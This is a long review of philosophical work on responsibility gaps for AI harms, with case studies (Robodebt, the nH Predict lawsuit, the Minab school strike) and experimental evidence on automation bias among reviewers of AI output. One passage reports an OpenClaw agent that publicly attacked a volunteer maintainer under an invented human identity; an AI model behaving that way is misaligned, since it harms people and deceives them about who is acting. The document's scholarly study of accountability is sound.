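The argument also has an unstated premise that somebody ought to be responsible. Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility our theories allow us to assign and the amount that strong intuitions require. If a storm flattens a house despite every reasonable precaution, there is no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect a culprit. Harm from AI feels different because people built the machine and chose to use it. But because people made those choices, the harm can usually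 be traced to someone who was careless.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate wrongly treats responsibility as one thing. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which have different causes and can arise even when a system does not use machine learning.

A culpability gap exists when someone has acted wrongly but nobody can fairly be blamed. One example is an avoidable crash involving an automated car. One company built the car, others supplied the software, other drivers' journeys provided data, and public agencies set the standards and licensed the driver. Each may have a good excuse, since none could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. If this happens regularly, everyone involved has less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

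A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient why she made a diagnosis, even a correct one.

Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a body that can question and judge them, such as a parliament or a court. Software moves discretion from the caseworker, whom a claimant can meet, to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on US states that hired contractors to automate welfare. When the systems made mistakes, some contractors could not or would not say why.

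An active responsibility gap occurs when people don't recognise their duty to see that things go well, or can't fulfil it. A manager at a technology company may believe that her product makes life more comfortable and that its effect on privacy is someone else's job. Soldiers may know the law of war but lack the training or courage to resist a superior who wants them to use a new weapon unlawfully.

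Da Silva objects that these problems are too different to share a name. Better explanations could close a public accountability gap without narrowing a culpability gap. He is right that the problems need different remedies, but that is also why the list is useful. A person harmed by a system may want an explanation, an apology, compensation and a promise that it won't happen again, and getting one does not guarantee the others.

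Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise three common responses to the responsibility gap. They call one of these, Matthias's view, fatalism because it treats the gap as new and impossible to close. Large bureaucracies produced harms without culprits long before machine learning, and people can design organisations to make such harms less likely.

Deflationism is the view that there is nothing new to worry about. Its most careful defenders, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care, and we accept this as long as engineers have reduced the risk as far as is feasible and have not concentrated it on a few people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think some culpability gaps are tolerable. But engineers have long-established standards of care for bridges, and the question in dispute is whether anyone can set comparable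 standards for AI.

Solutionism is the belief that one new tool will fix the problem. An engineer may expect explainable AI to solve it, but an explanation is of little use in an office where nobody has to listen to the claimant. A lawyer may propose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. That would at least compensate victims, but it would not by itself make anyone explain a decision or take more care over the next one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to design the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control, so that it responds to human reasons and its results can be traced to someone able to answer for them.

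### Is a gap always a problem?

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. In their view, if a designer, manufacturer or regulator accepted a risk that they should not have, they are indirectly to blame for the harm. Otherwise the harm is blameless, so there is no gap where blame should be.

They think the real danger is a control gap. A machine should respond to the relevant considerations roughly as a careful person would, so that the risk it poses is morally acceptable. If its control falls short of this, it has a control gap, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. For example, a self-driving car that fails to slow down near a school has a control gap from the day it leaves the factory.

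This is a strong reply to Matthias, and it has a practical advantage because it gives people a reason to look for problems before an accident. But it works only if we know what level of risk is acceptable, and the comparison with bridges ran into the same difficulty. The reply is also about blame, so it doesn't settle whether the doctor can explain her diagnosis.

John Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns decisions in which every option sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor may have one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. She can tell herself that the choice was easy, which is false, or accept full responsibility, which may haunt her for years. She can also pass the decision to a colleague, who then carries the burden, whereas leaving it to a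 machine means that nobody has to carry it.

Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worth the drawbacks. The machine does relieve the doctor, but someone still has to decide beforehand how it should rank patients. The family of the patient who died may also want to speak to a person. And it matters who gets to call a choice tragic. A benefits office that refuses claims because the government has cut its budget could call those refusals tragic choices, even though they result from a policy that ministers could change.

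The opposite complaint is that AI creates too much responsibility. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), begins with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on. If the child's parents ask him what happened, he owes them an answer. Kiener argues that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault.

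Kiener then imagines an automated car. Carol's software speeds up when the road looks clear, and occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither problem would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because answerability is not divided among the people who contributed. A minor contribution may weaken the duty to answer but does not remove it. The same goes for the testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. People whose mistakes played no part in the crash are not answerable for it, even if those mistakes would have caused it a moment later.

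Kiener and Matthias disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because many people could owe the victim an answer even if nobody is to blame. Kiener gives victims a right to answers, which Matthias's argument leaves out, but he allows an answer to be as short as "I did my best", with an assurance that the failure was beyond the speaker's control. That answer may mean a good deal from a lorry driver standing at the door, but fifty engineers could each give it truthfully without the victim learning why the car crashed.

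### Many hands and the nearest person

Political theorists call this difficulty the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can say who is responsible for it. It is much older than AI. Da Silva cites a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found sloppy management throughout the company, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault.

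A group can reach a decision that every member opposes. Suppose three managers agree to adopt a fraud model only if it is lawful, accurate and affordable, and they settle each question by majority vote. One doubts that it is lawful, another that it is accurate, and the third that it is affordable. Each question passes two to one, so the group adopts a model that all three think it should reject. If the model harms someone, each manager can point to having voted no on one of the questions. Da Silva describes a committee that imposes a pay cut in this way.

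Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, and that some organisations benefit from keeping them that way. They used 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to draw up 20 questions for identifying such arrangements, then applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent had publicly attacked a volunteer who maintained a software project after he rejected its code. It acted under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. The team found 17 of the 20 conditions that the questions test for. But they chose OpenClaw because it was a striking case and did not try the questions on a well-run system, so the result is little evidence of how common the problem is. Accountability is also impossible only while the arrangement lasts, and a rule that every agent must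 have a registered operator would change the arrangement.

When many people are involved in a decision, blame may be spread so widely that no one is held responsible, or it may fall on whoever was closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the second outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

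One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, faced a confusing situation and made serious mistakes. Elish argues that blaming pilot error overlooks how automation had made those mistakes more likely.

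An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. A person who is partly to blame can still be in a moral crumple zone if she bears far more of the blame than her share of control would justify.

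An office that adds a human reviewer to an AI system may be creating a "moral crumple zone", where the reviewer takes the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. That depends on whether reviewers can catch the system's errors, which experiments can test.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government recovered welfare payments through an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, that used no machine learning. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government presumed that the person owed a debt unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

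Suppose someone is out of work for half the year, then earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income is A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight on average. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the formula gives an overpayment of A$175 for each fortnight without work. The person gets a bill for A$2,275, even though they reported everything correctly and owe nothing.

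Anyone who has had irregular work could have spotted the mistake. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that this kind of averaging would be unlawful. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the leaders of her department that it was demanding money people did not owe. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case.

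The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt raised this way was unlawful. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government paid refunds, settled a class action, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and referred several people for further investigation. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

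Matthias's argument does not apply here, because the formula did exactly what its designers specified. People were to blame, and a public inquiry with legal powers could identify them. For four years, accountability failed, and so did the active responsibility of officials who had reason to doubt the scheme and let it continue. Front-line staff, who had not calculated the debts, had to defend them to the people who had received the letters. All this happened even though the calculation was readable, so Robodebt is strong evidence against treating opacity or machine learning as the main cause of responsibility gaps.

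### The nH Predict lawsuit

In the United States, many older people get their public health insurance through private Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, owns naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. NaviHealth's tool nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate, among other things, how long they will stay in a nursing facility.

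Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Lokken's estate and other patients or their families sued the company in 2023, alleging that it used an AI tool, nH Predict, in place of doctors to cut off care.

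UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians refuse coverage, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors. The tool helps coordinators plan for a patient's discharge and set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs care. Even on this account, a prediction can affect when someone's coverage is reviewed, although the coordinator makes the final decision on the date.

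The best-known figure in the case, a 90 per cent error rate, is an allegation about appeals, as Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients challenged were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. It would not show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower than 90 per cent.

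*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. NaviHealth took over these reviews in July 2019, and UnitedHealth began using the nH Predict tool for its plans at the same time. The increase does not establish that nH Predict caused the denials, because new staff or stricter policies could have had the same effect.

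A target that Potter reports from internal documents is more telling, if the court confirms it. In 2023 naviHealth wanted patients' stays to be within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm had projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. A coordinator working to that target would have a strong reason not to use their formal authority to approve more care.

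The company was in the best position to know about errors, since it could see how appeals ended. Its coordinators and medical directors could have kept the payments going. Nobody has yet had to answer for the denials at trial. In 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's own documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions, and the families can try to prove that it broke this promise. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they also argue that members overpaid, since the price included a review they did not get.

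The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on what the nH Predict tool was for, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how managers assessed and paid the coordinators, and what its internal AI review board had said. The court did not require the source code or the data. It considered the instructions and incentives around the tool more relevant to finding out who was responsible than the tool's calculations. It left for later the central question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

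*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. The timetable may slip, because on 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence, extended the deadline for the families' experts and asked both sides to propose other new dates.

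### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A United Nations mission put the total deaths at 157 and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

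American forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps select targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds, although the time anyone spent on each target would depend on how many people were checking and how much they had prepared before the war.

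Information about what went wrong comes mainly from the press. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review and reported that old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the four causes, but its headline mentions only AI. Blaming AI alone would suit whoever had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

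If these reports are right, people could have known. An up-to-date photograph might have revealed the school, and Newsweek's account includes warnings that went unheeded. Who could have stopped the strike is less clear. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

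The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it also delayed an intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released them.

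The strike has left a public accountability gap, because the military has not explained it to those entitled to judge it. Whether there is also a culpability gap depends on facts the inquiry should contain. If an officer ignored a warning or approved the target without asking how old the images were, this may be ordinary negligence, with a person to blame. If the officer saw a confident recommendation with no date on the images and had a minute to decide, blaming that officer alone would create a moral crumple zone. The investigators would then have to ask who designed the display, set the pace and cut the staff.

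## Do people who review an AI system's output still judge for themselves?

An officer who approves a target and a caseworker who opens a flagged claim both have the formal authority to disagree with the software. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments on people in that position. Most used short laboratory tasks, but a few took place in courts and child-protection offices, where the decisions affected real people.

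### How people and AI do together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the team used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores.

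Across 370 results, people working with AI did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the outcomes the researchers measured, an organisation would usually have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

The average covers two situations with opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the pooled studies, which used the same set-up for several tasks, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only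 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

A reviewer can make an AI system's results less accurate by changing right answers to wrong ones. Suppose the system is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer changes a share w of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. Together they are right in a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c of cases, so the review improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw. If the system is 90 per cent accurate and the reviewer changes 5 per cent of its right answers, the reviewer must correct 45 per cent of its mistakes to keep accuracy from falling. If the system is 98 per cent accurate, the same reviewer lowers accuracy even by correcting every mistake, because the changes to right answers remove 4.9 percentage points and the corrections add only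 2. A reviewer who approves everything is as accurate as the system, so high accuracy is not evidence that the reviewer used their own judgement.

The experiments may understate how well people can review an AI's output. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled result. In the typical experiment, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with that feedback. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), although the plausible range included zero.

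No experiment in the set assigned feedback at random, so this is promising but unproven. If it holds, learning is hard in a benefits office, because staff seldom get this kind of feedback.

Most of these experiments also predate the use of language models at work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial of 50 doctors. Those who could consult a language model scored 76 per cent on written cases and those who could not scored 74 per cent, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. Doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that was better at the task, so failing to use good advice can be as much of a problem as accepting bad advice.

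### How review fails

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. Reviewers make an error of commission when they accept a wrong recommendation, for example when a caseworker refuses an honest claim because the model flagged it. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the system did not flag it, such as an urgent message that the software left at the bottom of the queue.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested people in a flight simulator in 1999. Those with a highly reliable computer aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than those who watched the instruments unaided. People with the aid also followed its wrong instructions when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. Doctors make similar errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had misread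 as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in a tenth.

The two errors call for different precautions. Checking each flagged file more carefully can reduce errors of commission, but it doesn't help with unflagged files that reviewers never see. The DWP review that Foxglove investigated mixed in low-scoring cases and hid the scores. Including low-scoring cases gives caseworkers a chance to notice what the model missed, and hiding the scores prevents caseworkers from copying them.

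Lack of time contributes to both. A reviewer with two minutes for a file can read the recommendation but not the evidence. Experiments usually give people longer than they would have at work. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial on one study of doctors, in which Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that the usual time pressures of a clinic would probably compound such errors.

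Extra time doesn't help a reviewer much if they have nothing to check the output against. A caseworker who sees only the fields that went into the score can do little more than repeat the calculation, probably less well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an output more when it is harder to verify independently, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

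Incentives can make deference sensible for the reviewer even when it is bad for everyone else. Suppose a reviewer believes that a recommendation has a probability q of being wrong. Overriding a correct recommendation would bring blame B, and following a wrong one would bring blame F. By the same reasoning as for stopping a payment, a reviewer who only wants to avoid blame will override when q is greater than B/(B + F). If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, the reviewer needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the machine is wrong. A target like the one Potter reported at naviHealth, with discipline for staff who strayed from the projected length of stay, would raise B. Doctors in trials with fictional patients face no discipline either way, so those trials probably understate the effect of blame on deference.

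Reviewers can also start from the machine's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

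These figures show that a wrong suggestion can lead specialists to misread an image they would normally read correctly. They do not predict what happens in a screening clinic, because the product was fictitious and its error rate was high.

### A judge with a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then converts the scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the tool's output.

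Measuring the judge's mistakes is difficult because nobody can observe what a person given bail would have done if released without it. Randomly assigning people to two groups still lets researchers compare the judge's error in each. Let b be the share of people on whom the judge imposes bail, m the share whom the judge releases without bail and who then offend, and r the share who would offend if released without bail. Bail was unnecessary for b − (r − m) of them. Adding the missed offenders, m, gives a total error of b + 2m − r. Because r is the same on average in both groups, it cancels when the researchers subtract one group's error from the other's, leaving only b and m, which they can count.

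The tool made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2 per cent of cases without the tool and 25.6 per cent with it. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70 per cent of the time when the judge had not seen it and 75 per cent of the time when the judge had. This judge was evidently still exercising judgement when given the recommendations.

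The tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following it automatically would have imposed unnecessary bail on many more people than the judge's decisions did. This was particularly true for non-white defendants. As with the fraud threshold, the choice between the two depends on values. The judge's decisions are clearly preferable if unnecessary bail counts as a serious harm, and less clearly so if the court cares mainly about preventing crime.

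The results are interim and, as Grimon and Mills point out in their study of child protection, come from a single judge. But they are consistent with Dyevre's (2026) review of research on bail, sentencing and parole, *Man and Machine*, which concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a newer randomised trial of the same tool in Utah, with data on everything the judges could read at the time, including the police's written grounds for arrest. Such data could help researchers find out what judges know that a score leaves out.

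### Child-protection workers with a risk score

The best evidence that review can work comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect. They had to decide within minutes which families to investigate, and they investigated about 30 per cent.

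For families in the treatment group, the teams could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5 per cent, and a score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance. The teams did not have to use the score, but their notes recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

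Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by what happened to the children afterwards. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment into an index of harm. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21 per cent, although that result alone narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068).

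The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or high-scoring children more often. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the team had the score, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Among those they chose to investigate, investigators found existing injuries in about 11 per cent of cases when the team had the score, compared with 6 per cent without it.

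The workers could improve on the score because they had information that the software did not use. It used the family's past contact with the authorities but not the new allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though state law required an investigation. A child with a long history might score 20 when the latest call described nothing that amounted to abuse. Managers had trained the teams on examples like these.

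When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody in their notes, and more often used words that compared the present with the past. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the current report. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The workers received no explanation of any individual score, but knowing what the model predicted and what kinds of facts it used seems to have been enough.

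The county could not lawfully let the score decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone would have. Access to the score also appeared to remove a large excess of investigations among low-scoring Black children, but this evidence is weaker because the whole trial included only 170 Black children. The study found no clear change in how often people reported the same families again. It covers one county and one carefully designed tool, and its explanation, based on the notes, is tentative.

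Dane County and Colorado differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. One difference is that the judge received a recommendation, while the social workers received a score for past risk. Past risk is a narrower question than whether to send an investigator today, so the team still had to make that decision.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the doctor trials of 2025 and 2026, researchers planted mistakes to see who would notice them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Consulting the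 recommendations was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given flawed advice on some cases scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the correct advice on the other three cases helped both groups equally, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points. The training clearly had not made these doctors immune to bad advice. But the comparison group had correct advice, so the gap reflects both the harm of being misled and the loss of useful help. The trial does not show how much worse the misled doctors did than they would have done without AI advice.

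*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared members of the public with doctors. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and tried to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Each participant saw the AI's answer alone or with one of three kinds of explanation.

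| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer and its confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| The important part of the image marked | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| A language model's written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations produced the largest average gain because the AI was usually right, but they also did the most harm when it was wrong. At these rates, average accuracy would be higher with written explanations than with the answer alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. An office that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose them and might never notice the extra harm.

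In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named skin conditions from photographs, a much harder task. AI helped them a great deal, and wrong advice with a written explanation did not reduce their accuracy as it did the public's. Xu and colleagues describe the doctors as resilient, but without AI the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. The radiologists who were misled about mammograms were far more accurate to begin with, and their accuracy fell a great deal.

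Experience also affects who gains from correct advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Less experienced doctors therefore have the most to gain from advice, but they are often the least able to check it.

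Results from ordinary practice are less alarming, though harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers checked whether doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. They tried to tell from the clinical notes which doctors had received its help, and did hardly better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have left the same kind of notes.

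### Explanations, delay, reasons and warnings

Explanations may not help reviewers catch mistakes as much as employers often hope. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across their experiments, and the study of doctors that AuntMinnieEurope covered reached a similar result. When clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, they were right 61.7 per cent of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

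The form of an AI system's explanation may affect how well people judge its output. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. A bare diagnosis or a ranked list of five possibilities produced no significant gain. The list was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives, but when both the top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists with the list followed that diagnosis 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent in the other two AI groups.

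Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing an AI's reasoning helps doctors find and correct errors. Their figures leave some doubt, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses almost exactly as often as those who saw only the answer. The version of GPT-4 that gave its reasoning was also right slightly more often, in 80 per cent of cases against 75 per cent. The advantage of seeing the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was not significant when the researchers analysed only the cases where all versions were equally right or wrong.

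Delaying the AI's advice should keep it from shaping a reviewer's first impression. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that asking people for an initial decision before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance. Xu and colleagues also found that when the advice was wrong, both doctors and members of the public did worse if they saw it before making their own judgement.

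A more recent trial complicates the case for delaying the AI's opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticised both. Doctors scored 75 per cent with ordinary resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave its opinion second and 85 per cent when it went first. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, but doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first than when it went second.

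These results are compatible, because early advice helps when it is good and hurts when it is bad. Delaying the advice is therefore most valuable where the system makes many mistakes or where a mistake would have serious consequences. Everett and colleagues also found a problem with using AI for second opinions. When the doctor went first, the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The AI's list had apparently been influenced by the doctor's answer. An office that wants an independent second opinion should have the software produce its answer without access to the reviewer's.

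The same trial gives reason to hope that better-designed AI tools can help doctors more. It used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which an ordinary chatbot gave doctors almost no advantage. The AI alone performed about equally well in both trials, so structured comparison and criticism may explain why doctors gained more in this one, although the two trials used different doctors.

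Some older evidence supports making people justify their decisions. In a 2000 follow-up to their flight-simulator study, Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance, and others that they would have to account for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors of omission and commission. But many offices ask for written reasons only when someone overrides the system, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing and so encourages the deference the rule is supposed to prevent. A fairer rule would ask for reasons whether people accept or override the system's output, or in a random sample of all cases.

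Warnings can help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based on its average rating from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

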